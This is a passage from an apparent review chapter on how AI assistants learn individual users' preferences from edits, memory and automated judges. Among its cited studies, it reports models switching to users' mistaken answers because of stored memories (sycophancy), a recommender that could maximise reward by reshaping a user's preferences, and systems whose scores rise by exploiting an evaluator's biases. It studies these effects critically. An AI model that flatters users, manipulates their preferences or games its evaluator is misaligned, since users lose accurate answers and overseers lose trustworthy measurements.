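PAHF and TellOnce learn from corrections in words, such as "I like Sprite most now", but an editor usually makes changes without explaining them. Parts of these methods would still work with edits. An edit is also feedback given after the assistant has acted, so an assistant that learned from edits could notice when the editor's preferences change. It could also ask a question before drafting and check its drafts against any written rule, whatever its source. But an edit leaves the rule and its scope unstated. TellOnce adds a rule only if it can quote the user's words in support, so it would learn nothing from an edit made without comment.

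Chen and colleagues measured how much it helps when a user explains what an assistant should remember. Each week, their simulated user asked the assistant ten questions about past conversations and supplied the right answer whenever it made a mistake. With explicit feedback, the user also stated what kind of information to remember. With implicit feedback, the assistant had to infer this from the questions and corrections. After ten weeks, the assistant's written policies matched the user's true preferences 95% of the time with explicit feedback and 63% with implicit feedback. Only 37% of the substantial revisions it made from implicit feedback moved the policy closer to what the user wanted, while 46% moved it further away.

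The implicit condition is still easier than learning from edits, because the user corrected every mistake and confirmed every right answer, whereas the editor leaves some faults alone and accepts some drafts unread. The 46% figure is a reason not to rewrite a rule after every edit. An assistant could instead treat a rewritten rule as provisional and ask the editor to confirm it when it would affect many drafts.

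Silent edits also make it harder to recognise a change. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe how an assistant's belief about a user should respond to new evidence. For a preference with a few possible values $z$, their formula becomes

$$b_t(z) \propto p(o_t \mid z) \sum_{z'} p(z \mid z')\, b_{t-1}(z')$$

The sum weights the previous belief $b_{t-1}$ by the probability $p(z \mid z')$ that the preference has just changed from $z'$ to $z$. The other factor is the probability of the new observation $o_t$ if the preference is now $z$.

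Suppose the assistant is sure that the editor wants short summaries, and allows a 1% chance before each draft that she has switched to longer ones. If she still wants short summaries, she lengthens a short draft 5% of the time, for reasons specific to the report. If she has switched, she lengthens it 80% of the time. The probability that she has switched is 14% after she lengthens one draft, 74% after two in a row, and 98% after three. She could have settled the matter by stating her new preference in one sentence. If she reads only 30% of the drafts, she will lengthen only about one in four even after switching, so the assistant may need a dozen drafts or more to be confident.

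### Recording evidence, scope and status

In practice, Lu and colleagues use a small LLM instead of calculating these probabilities. They trained one model for all users to read a person's history and write short records for a larger, frozen model. Each record contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. For the editor, a record might be "no introductory sentence; eleven edits since March; news summaries; active". If she changes her mind, the status becomes "superseded", and if she asks the assistant to stop using the preference, it becomes "retracted". Systems that overwrite old notes don't keep a record of which change occurred.

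HabitusMem writes new records for every request and includes only those relevant to that request. The table compares it with other kinds of memory on two benchmarks, using Qwen3.5-397B as the frozen model. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users with long histories. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, and the agent attempted each task four times.

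| What the model had | Questions answered correctly | Tasks completed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 1.8% |
| A-MEM, the best competing memory | 48.9% | 10.0% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 13.1% |
| The full history | 56.9% | 13.0% |
| The user's true preferences | not tested | 11.9% |

HabitusMem did nearly as well on the questions as the full history, with about a sixtieth of the text. But the agent completed only 13% of its tasks reliably, so it is far from ready to shop unsupervised. Knowing the user's true preferences did not help it more. Many of its failures must therefore come from carrying out the task rather than from inferring what the user wants.

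Removing the labels for evidence, scope and status lowered accuracy on the questions by only 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 with a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Hiding the current request from the small LLM lowered Qwen's accuracy by 14 points, so most of the benefit came from selecting what mattered for the request.

The labels also work only if the frozen model uses them. In one set of ten tests, a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the question was about time alone. The records gave the right scope every time, but Qwen answered all ten questions correctly and DeepSeek only two. When a newer preference had replaced an old one, each model answered nine of ten questions correctly.

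### Preferences applied to questions of fact

A learned preference about style can also affect answers about facts. Suppose the editor often deletes "may" and "in a small sample" from summaries, and the assistant stores the rule "state findings without hedging". She then asks whether the bus-fare study supports its headline. Her taste in wording has no bearing on the answer, but with this rule in its prompt the model may sound more certain than the evidence allows. The same could happen if she tends to accept summaries that agree with her views and the system learns that she likes agreement.

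LLMs tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory makes this tendency worse. They took 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer. For each, they generated an earlier conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken belief that pointed to a wrong answer. A model then answered the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with what a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had been right without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

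| What GPT-5.2 had | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. Mem0 caused this with an average of only 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens, per dilemma. The effect on science and medicine was small. The models may have treated a stored moral opinion as a value the user wanted them to respect, which is harder to do with a claim about chemistry.

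Much of the damage occurs when the system extracts memories, because it keeps what the user said and drops the reply that corrected it. When the assistant in the earlier conversation argued against the user's mistake, the rate fell from 25% to 16% with Zep but barely changed with Mem0. Extracting memories from the assistant's side of the conversation as well, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, reduced the problem. Memory helped when the user had been right, correcting between 72% and 87% of the model's wrong answers on the moral dilemmas. The models evidently follow what is in memory without checking whether it is right.

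*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also finds that models answer factual questions less accurately when a memory hints at a wrong answer. *PersistBench* (2026) includes memories about the user's identity, which can lead a model to flatter the user, and claims of expertise, which can lead it to defer to an expert's mistaken opinion. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether an assistant confirms memories it does not have.

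Most of this happens because the system doesn't limit where a memory applies, which it can do in the same way as for any other preference. TellOnce instructs the agent not to treat learned rules as factual evidence about the task. A stricter design would answer the editor's factual question with no preference memory in the prompt, then use the memory only to set the length and tone. GPT-5.2 answered 95% of the moral dilemmas correctly without context and 56% with Mem0, so the extra model call could be worthwhile.

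### Inspection, correction and deletion

The editor could catch some of these errors if she could see what the assistant has stored, and some existing tools make this fairly easy. The text file in Li and colleagues' experiment is MEMORY.md, where nanobot, an open-source personal assistant, summarises old conversations. A user can open such a file and move a rule from a general heading to one for private tasks. TellOnce, available as an add-on for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI, keeps each rule with its scope, its exceptions and the feedback behind it, so a user can also see why the rule exists.

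She can also correct the memory by speaking to the assistant. TellOnce treats "be detailed this time" as an exception and keeps the stored rule, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the rule. A clear statement can be very effective. In Bensal and colleagues' test, the rate of sycophantic answers on moral dilemmas with Mem0 fell from 42% to 7% when the user admitted the mistake during the earlier conversation.

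Asking an assistant to forget something is less reliable. Lu and colleagues ran ten tests in which the user had withdrawn a preference. HabitusMem marked the preference as retracted every time, but Qwen answered only one of the ten questions correctly and DeepSeek two. A record that describes the withdrawn preference shows it to the model again. Lu and colleagues argue that the record is useful because it lets the model recognise and avoid the preference when it is worded differently. In one example, a user asked the assistant to forget a love of modernist architecture, and the record helped the model reject three suggestions that alluded to it. Given the poor test results, though, it would be safer for a program to remove retracted records before they reach the prompt.

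Deleting the record may not be enough, either. HabitusMem rebuilds its records from the raw history, so a deleted preference can return with the next request unless the system also deletes or marks the conversations it came from. CIPHER has a similar problem because it merges old descriptions into new ones and stores the result. By the time the editor deletes "no dramatic adjectives", a dozen later items may contain it. The assistant therefore needs to record which edits and earlier descriptions each item came from, so that it can find every item derived from a deleted one.

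LLMs are not yet good enough to decide alone what to delete from memory. Tao and colleagues gave 20 models a correct memory and a new conversation, and asked them to update the memory. The best model scored 41 out of 100 on deletions, a measure that penalizes both wrong deletions and missed ones. Until models improve, an assistant should show the editor what it proposes to delete and keep a copy that she can restore, unless she has asked it to erase the information for good.

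## Teaching an automated judge one expert's standards

An editor who can correct her assistant's memory still cannot read everything the assistant writes. Suppose her magazine wants to compare two models' summaries of 1,000 old reports. Grading those 2,000 summaries at three minutes each would take her 100 hours. An LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models, could do it overnight if its judgments matched hers. The judge could also choose the best of several drafts before she sees any of them, or test whether a new rule would have improved earlier drafts.

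An automated judge that hasn't been taught an expert's standards applies general ones. Databricks' *MemAlign* gives the example of a customer who complains about being charged twice. A support bot explains the mistake and promises a refund within a week. The LLM judge approves the reply because it is correct and complete, but the company's expert rejects it as cold because it didn't begin by reassuring the customer.

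### Principles and cases in one prompt

MemAlign is also the name of Databricks' method for teaching a judge from an expert's written comments without changing the model's weights. The results below come from Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform that includes the method.

Suppose the editor rejects a summary and writes, "Our readers care about the rent figures, but the summary puts them last." An LLM turns this comment into a general principle, such as "put the figures that affect readers first". The summary can go into a second store with her verdict and comment, especially if the judge had graded it wrongly. To grade a new summary, the judge receives all the principles and the most relevant stored cases (five in the main experiments). If the editor changes her mind, she can delete or overwrite a record.

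Databricks tested MemAlign on public benchmarks for qualities such as correctness, and on data from the company Flo Health that medical experts had annotated. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, learned from up to 50 examples per dataset. On ten of the datasets, learning cost about $0.03 and took 40 seconds on average. Prompt optimizers, which search for a better prompt by testing many versions on labelled examples, cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes. MemAlign makes each later judgement up to a second slower, because it has to search its memory.

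On examples it had learned from, the MemAlign judge was often more than 90% accurate, while the optimizers often levelled off between 70% and 90%. This accuracy is less impressive because the judge can retrieve the expert's verdict on the very case it is grading, but it does show that the judge retains corrections. On new examples, MemAlign was better than the optimizers at judging whether answers were correct and about equally good on the other criteria. Databricks gives no results for a single expert.

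Databricks also compared labels with written comments to labels alone, on one dataset about interpreting technical terms. Comments worked slightly better when the judge had five examples or fewer, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. Labels without comments may therefore teach a judge nearly as much as labels with them, if there are enough. But each label in this test answered a known question. The editor's rejections without comments are more ambiguous, so she would probably have to reject many more drafts to teach the judge the same thing.

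*Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code* (Nosov, Martinović and colleagues) describes how Databricks used the method on one of its own products, an AI agent that writes data-analysis notebooks. Human experts graded 50 notebooks from 1 to 3 on each of nine aspects and gave a short reason for each grade. The judge's average error fell significantly on three of the nine aspects. For the handling of missing data, it fell from 0.47 points to 0.05 on notebooks the judge had not learned from.

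When the judge had only the principles and no stored cases, it lost all its improvement on missing data, and its error on experiment logging rose from 0.06 to 0.40. Principles can therefore make a good judge worse when there are no cases to show their limits. The judge also failed to improve at assessing how well a notebook explored its data, where the human graders disagreed most. That disagreement is a reason to learn from one expert at a time, although someone then has to choose the expert.

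### Principles inferred from choices alone

Many experts leave verdicts but no comments. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, infer principles from nothing more than choices between two texts. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model judges texts by it. The inverse problem is to find the constitution $c$, with at most $n$ principles, that best reproduces existing choices:

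$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ are the person's choices and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows $c$.

Suppose the editor has chosen between two drafts 40 times. For each pair, an LLM proposes several principles that would explain her choice, such as "choose the summary that opens with the finding". Many of these are near-duplicates, so the algorithm clusters them by embedding similarity and keeps one at random from each cluster. For each pair, an LLM then works out which draft each remaining principle favours, or whether the principle is irrelevant. A principle's score is the number of choices it gets right minus the number it gets wrong. "Open with the finding" might apply to 30 pairs and get 24 right, for a score of 18, while "avoid promotional adjectives" might apply to ten and get nine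 right, for a score of 8. The algorithm discards principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the $n$ best of the rest.

The 10% rule prevents overly specific principles. It would also remove "never identify a confidential source" if only three of the 40 pairs raised the issue, however much the editor cares about it.

To test whether an automated judge could follow unusual preferences, Findeis and colleagues reversed the majority's choices in a dataset of human preferences. When the judge, GPT-4o, was given principles learned from 65 reversed choices, it agreed with 66% of new reversed choices, compared with 27% without the principles.

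Their evidence on individuals is much thinner. They picked two users with different tastes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and inferred three principles for each. Each user's principles improved the judge's agreement with that user but not with the other. But the users had made only 9 and 12 choices, and the researchers tested the principles on the same choices they had inferred them from. So few choices are easy to fit by accident. Among 100 principles that pick at random, about two would match at least eight of nine choices and so look excellent.

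Even a principle that predicts a person's new choices may not be the reason for them. In two large collections of human choices, Findeis and colleagues found that favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched the person's choice about 57% of the time. Hardly anyone sets out to reward excessive length, but longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted. The editor's choices, like her edits, can have several explanations. If the algorithm produces the principle "choose the shorter summary" when she was objecting to introductions, the judge will approve short drafts that omit the finding.

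A judge may also fail to apply a principle in its prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criteria and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 17% did in one set and 32% in another. Reversed medical criteria are an extreme case, since they contradict what a model has learned about good advice. Inverse Constitutional AI partly guards against this problem by testing its principles and keeping only those that an LLM can use to reproduce the choices. When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering, results got worse on every dataset.

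### Criteria that change during grading

These methods treat an expert's verdicts as evidence of a standard she already has. But in *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people working out their standards as they graded. Nine practitioners with experience building LLM systems used a tool called EvalGen to set up automatic checks of an LLM's output. The LLM had extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and wrote several versions of a check for each criterion, either as program code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the participants graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their grades.

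Having a person choose the criteria helped in one of two tests. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems did equally well.

But the participants needed criteria to grade the outputs and could find those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output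 they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

Criteria drift is a problem for any method that assumes a fixed hidden standard, such as the vector $w_*$ in coactive learning. If the editor's standard depends on the drafts she has seen, her early and late verdicts reflect slightly different standards, and collecting more of both will not reconcile them. Liang and colleagues' analysis of preference drift allows the standard to change, but limits the number of changes in advance. When drafts cause the changes, every new model or prompt can cause another.

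A system that learns from the editor should therefore store each verdict with the criteria she was using at the time. When she changes a criterion, the system can look for old cases whose verdicts would change under the new version and ask her to grade them again. Otherwise a judge like MemAlign's may receive her new principle together with old verdicts that contradict it.

The EvalGen study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have stopped changing with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants revised their criteria in response to particular outputs. They compare grading to the work of a court, where new cases keep raising new questions.

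Later work mostly builds on the finding without testing it again. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that derives scoring criteria from the outputs instead of asking for them in advance, and *RubricCraft* (2026) names EvalGen as its closest precedent. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) provides some independent support. In that study, people who graded chatbots' answers over several rounds reinterpreted the criteria, confused one with another and judged similar cases differently. However, the second round presented the criteria only as questions, which may explain some of the change.

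### Predicting individual raters

Even if a person's standard shifts a little, it may still be predictable, and the best predictor is usually her past judgements. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness from 2,614 people. Including each rater's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions slightly. Including an identification number for each rater, which let the model learn that rater's habits, improved them much more. Adding the demographics to the number made no substantial difference. Neither the demographics nor the number improved predictions for people who were not in the training data.

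If the model isn't retrained, past judgements have to go into the prompt. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 32 trained annotators, who chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers, or said they had no preference. The annotators then watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. With eight past judgements and explanations in the prompt, the recommended model's accuracy rose from 48% to 58% on harmlessness and from 50% to 56% on helpfulness.

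The explanations helped most but took about five times as long to collect as the logs of clicks and reading times. The logs tended to lower accuracy. Mouse and gaze data did help Chang and colleagues predict preferences, but they trained a model to interpret the data, whereas He and colleagues put a list of events into the prompt.

The method did not significantly beat a simple rule that always guesses each person's most frequent verdict. It did learn something about each person, because it worked better with that person's own examples than with other people's. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method gave the annotator's exact verdict 36% to 37% of the time, while a judge that follows the majority would get all of these cases wrong.

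A few examples may not be enough to show how a person judges. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who had decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. A classifier identified the annotator from a single decision and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When given the average of 50 decisions, it was right 96% of the time. The annotators had stable habits, but the content of each item largely hid them in any single decision.

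Chen and colleagues then had a small model, Qwen3-4B, predict the decisions. It was right 47% of the time with no history, 49% with a written profile alone, and 55% with the profile and 50 past decisions in the prompt. Training a separate adapter for each annotator raised this to 64%. Larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and training.

Experts are harder to imitate when their criteria depend on knowledge outside the text. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to predict nine experts' scores for business proposals. On average, the model matched the expert's score exactly 16% of the time without examples, 27% with a few examples in the prompt and 33% with an adapter for each expert. They also edited the model's weights, first with information about the expert's background and then with the expert's stated criteria as well. Adding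 the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. The experts had written their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may have been rationalizations. Averaged over the editing experiments, accuracy was 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness.

When experts cannot reliably state their reasons, or have no time to, an LLM can try to reconstruct them. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about each item up to 16 times and kept the first line of reasoning that ended in the human score. Training a small model on this reasoning raised its rank correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.28, while training on scores alone did not help. For models they could not train, they had an LLM use the reasoning to rewrite the grading guidelines, which raised the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.36.

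The editor's assistant could use the second approach on her unexplained rejections. However, the study's human scores were a consensus, and the researchers had removed items on which raters strongly disagreed. The reasoning may also reach her verdict without matching hers, just as a principle may reproduce her choices without being her reason for them.

Soft prompt tuning falls between prompting and fine-tuning. It trains a short series of numerical vectors that precede the text in the model's input. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used it in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* to fit judges to average human ratings.

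| Method | What training changes | Whose judgements it fits |
|---|---|---|
| MemAlign (Databricks) | Nothing | Experts or benchmark labels |
| Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis and colleagues) | Nothing | A group or one person |
| EvalGen (Shankar and colleagues) | Nothing | One user |
| Past judgements with explanations (He and colleagues) | Nothing | One person |
| Rewritten guidelines (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing | A consensus |
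| Soft prompts (Janusko and colleagues) | Input vectors only | An average |
| Training on reconstructed reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | Model weights | A consensus |
| Rater numbers (Orlikowski and colleagues) | Shared adapter | Many individuals |
| Adapters for annotators (Chen and colleagues) | One adapter per person | One person |
| Adapters or edited weights (Lin and colleagues) | Weights for each expert | One expert |

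### The expert's own inconsistency

A judge cannot reliably predict verdicts that the expert would not repeat. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. They do not give the number of cases, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. If the figure is roughly right, the adapters' 33% was not far below the rate at which the experts agreed with themselves.

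Exact agreement is a strict measure for such scales. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar check in which people rated how alike two texts were on a five-point scale. When they later rated the same pair in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, the ceiling can be calculated. Let $m$ be the probability that the editor gives her more usual verdict on a particular draft. Two separate readings agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, while a judge that always gives her more usual verdict agrees with any one reading with probability $m$. If $m$ is 0.9 for every draft, she agrees with herself 82% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with her 90% of the time. But she would also agree with herself 82% of the time if she were certain about 64% of drafts and tossed a coin for the rest. Then no judge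 could do better than 82%. In general, if she repeats a share $r$ of her verdicts, the ceiling lies between

$$r \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}$$

This assumes that she has forgotten her first verdict and that her standard has not changed since. The assistant could estimate $r$ by mixing 50 old drafts in with new ones after a few months. If $r$ were 82%, the standard error would be about five percentage points. He and colleagues did not measure repeat verdicts, so nobody can tell how much of the error in their best results a better method could remove.

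An expert may also be more consistent about where to divide a text than about how to label the parts. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but often chose different labels. This is limited evidence, from one reader and three myths. If the same is true of editing, though, an editor would cut the same sentence on both occasions but give different reasons, and her edits would be more consistent evidence than her explanations.

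### Selecting drafts and certifying them

A learned judge that both chooses the best drafts and reports how good they are tends to overstate their quality, because drafts it scores too high are more likely to be chosen. Suppose the true quality of drafts and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of ten drafts, the winner's score is on average 2.2 points above that of a typical draft, but its true quality is only 1.1 points higher, so half of the apparent improvement is the judge's error.

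The problem gets worse when developers revise a system repeatedly to raise its score. Nosov and colleagues say their judges are for both guiding changes to the product and measuring the quality of its notebooks. If such a judge slightly overrates long explanations, each revision can raise the reported score by making the explanations longer. *EPC* (2026) warns that an agent learning from an evaluator's feedback can adapt to that evaluator's preferences even if the evaluator was well calibrated at the start.

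A second LLM judge is only a partial safeguard, because it may share the first one's biases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation, since they can agree while moving away from human judgement. Chen and colleagues used one measure to choose among versions of their trained models, then checked the results with both a different automatic measure and human readers.

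The editor is the final check on her assistant. She could grade a random sample of new drafts without knowing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include drafts the judge rejected, because otherwise she would never see the good ones it had discarded. Her grades must stay out of the judge's memory until the test is over. After that, the judge can learn from them, but the next test will need new drafts.

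## Whose judgement a system should learn

The magazine editor was the only person who corrected her assistant's drafts, so there was no question whose standards it should learn. But in many workplaces, several people edit the same text. Suppose a hospital has an assistant that drafts letters to patients after their appointments. A junior doctor edits each draft, a senior doctor edits the junior doctor's version, and the patient reads the result. The hospital also has a written standard for all such letters.

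One draft is for a patient with high blood pressure who is starting on 5 mg of amlodipine, a common drug for the condition.

| Who | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|
| Junior doctor | Deletes "We hope this letter finds you well" |
| Junior doctor | Replaces "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" |
| Senior doctor | Changes "hypertension" back to "high blood pressure" |
| Senior doctor | Adds that the drug can make the ankles swell |
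| Hospital standard | Requires plain words and a phone number |
| Nobody | Corrects "twice a day", although the prescription is for once a day |
| Patient | Phones to ask why the letter and the box disagree |

A system that compared the draft only with the letter the hospital sent would miss the dispute over "hypertension", because the senior doctor restored the original wording. It would also treat the wrong dose as something two doctors had approved. The system needs every version, with a record of who made each change and in what role.

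### Behaviour and considered judgement

The simplest policy is to learn from the junior doctor's edits as they are. He uses the assistant most, collecting his edits takes no extra work, and nobody has to decide what he really wants. If the drafts need less editing, he has more time for patients.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) object in *The Inversion Problem* that a system can predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what the person wants. Their example is a "smart" pantry that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, so keeps only small bags in the house. The pantry replaces them with larger and larger bags because the owner always finishes them. To learn what the owner wants, the pantry would have to infer a state of mind from the eating, and more data about eating would not be enough.

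They also describe an audit of Facebook. Its feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States, or another religion in India, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. Yet users said they valued those friends' posts just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern.

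The junior doctor may likewise delete explanations late in a shift because short letters are quicker to check, then wish he had kept them when he rereads the letters on a quiet morning. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting a few deliberate judgements and using them to interpret the much larger record of behaviour. The doctor could reread ten of his letters each month. If he restores explanations only in those he edited after eight in the evening, the system can give less weight to late deletions and keep learning from the rest.

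Reflection has faults too, which is an argument for learning from behaviour without correcting it. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that practised, automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones, and that nobody can hope to measure a person's true preferences. Lin and colleagues found that using experts' stated criteria can make predictions of their scores worse. But correcting for biases in behaviour can still help, even if the correction is imperfect. Search engines improved their results by allowing for people's habit of clicking on whatever is near the top, without knowing much else about what each person was thinking.

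### Preferences that the assistant can change

Considered judgements also change over time, and the assistant may be one of the causes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them. He values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of his evaluations at the time,

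$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $\theta_t$ is his state of mind at time $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the situations before and after it. Over any period of more than two steps, the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, since −100 + 100 + 100 is already positive.

Judging everything by the preferences Bob had at the start would prevent this, but it would also lock them in. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that standard would be to keep him one, even if he later had doubts.

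The junior doctor's training is meant to change some of his standards. An assistant that kept to those of his first month would go on producing a beginner's letters. But an assistant that follows his latest standards can reduce his edits by shifting those standards. Suppose the hospital tries two styles of draft for 12 weeks each. He changes ten words per letter in the plain drafts throughout. In drafts full of jargon, he changes 15 words per letter for the first four weeks, then only two once he is used to the jargon. That averages 6.3 words per letter, so a system that keeps whichever style needs less editing will choose the jargon, even though nobody designed it to influence him and the model's weights never changed.

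Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find a flaw in each. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. One of the cautious ones requires a policy $\pi$ to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every state of mind the person could reach:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

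Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total value as judged in state of mind $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The jargon would fail this test if the doctor, as he was in his first month, would rather have written the letters himself. But a push towards plainer writing would also fail if he resented it at the time, even if he was grateful later.

### Standards that belong to the role

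Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024) conclude from such problems that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, and that the people with a stake in its work should negotiate those standards. Preferences are then evidence of what the standards require. The hospital's assistant should write good letters to patients, and the junior doctor's edits count as far as they show what a good letter is.

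They point out that developers already do something similar. When annotators compare two answers, they usually report which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would enjoy more. An assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, but its role would determine how it used them. For instance, it could follow the junior doctor's dislike of greetings when writing his letters, but not his fondness for the word "hypertension".

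People disagree about what a role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to negotiation, but a hospital's managers are likely to have more influence in that negotiation than its patients. The negotiators would also need some view of whose judgement should count on which question.

### The recognised expert

There is an obvious case for learning the senior doctor's judgement, because she knew the letter needed a warning and the junior doctor did not. Equal votes are a democratic norm, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether that norm should apply when people evaluate AI output. The judgements of more experienced evaluators might reasonably count for more.

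On a question with a right answer, probability theory shows how much more. If people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and neither answer is more likely beforehand, the most accurate weighted vote gives a person who is right with probability $p$ the weight

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the senior doctor is right 95% of the time, her weight is 2.94. A junior doctor who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. The senior doctor should therefore outweigh two such junior doctors, whose weights add up to 2.77, but not three.

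The two doctors in the example do not judge independently, though. He reads the assistant's version and she reads his, which is how they both missed the wrong dose. If neither checked the dose, their agreement is almost no evidence that it is right.

An expert's verdict on a given day can also differ from the one her expertise would support. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call a rounded zone that is shorter and wider, and a system trained on their calls would learn that zone instead. Some of these errors are also unjust. Clinicians are more likely to overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients, and a system that imitated them would do the same.

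Where a rule or measurement exists, as with the strike zone, the system can use it directly. Otherwise, the hospital could record how long the expert had been at work and give less weight to edits she made at the end of a long shift. Her authority also has limits. She knows which side effects matter, but after 20 years of using medical vocabulary, she may no longer notice which words confuse patients.

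### The organisation that answers for the letter

The hospital is accountable for any harm the letter causes. It also has reason to keep letters consistent, since a patient may get them from several doctors and should find the phone number in every one.

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose a hierarchy for such cases. The company that provides the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal. That company, or the organisation that runs the application, can add other restrictions and requirements, such as a style guide. Users can personalise anything these rules leave open. No level can override the one above it. The junior doctor could therefore drop the greeting, but he could not bring back "hypertension" if a hospital rule required plain words.

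Kirk and colleagues call the power of the upper levels both an opportunity and a threat, because their decisions bind everyone below. A hospital might require phrases that protect it from complaints but tell patients less than they need to know. Legal responsibility for a letter also does not make managers good judges of its contents. A hospital can meet both objections by limiting its own layer to rules it is willing to publish and defend, and letting doctors decide the rest. The system should never add a rule to that layer just because managers often make the same edit.

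### A jury that keeps its disagreements

Senior doctors also disagree with one another. A system that learned only the majority view would lose the minority's votes and reasons. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed an alternative for a program that classifies online comments as toxic or not. Their model predicts how each annotator would rate a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. The person in charge then specifies the make-up of a 12-member jury, for instance by gender, race and political affiliation. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages.

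Modelling individuals made the predictions much more accurate. The jury model's average error in predicting one person's rating was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every annotator. A version given only the groups each person belonged to had an error of 0.81. The standard classifier did worst for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the jury model.

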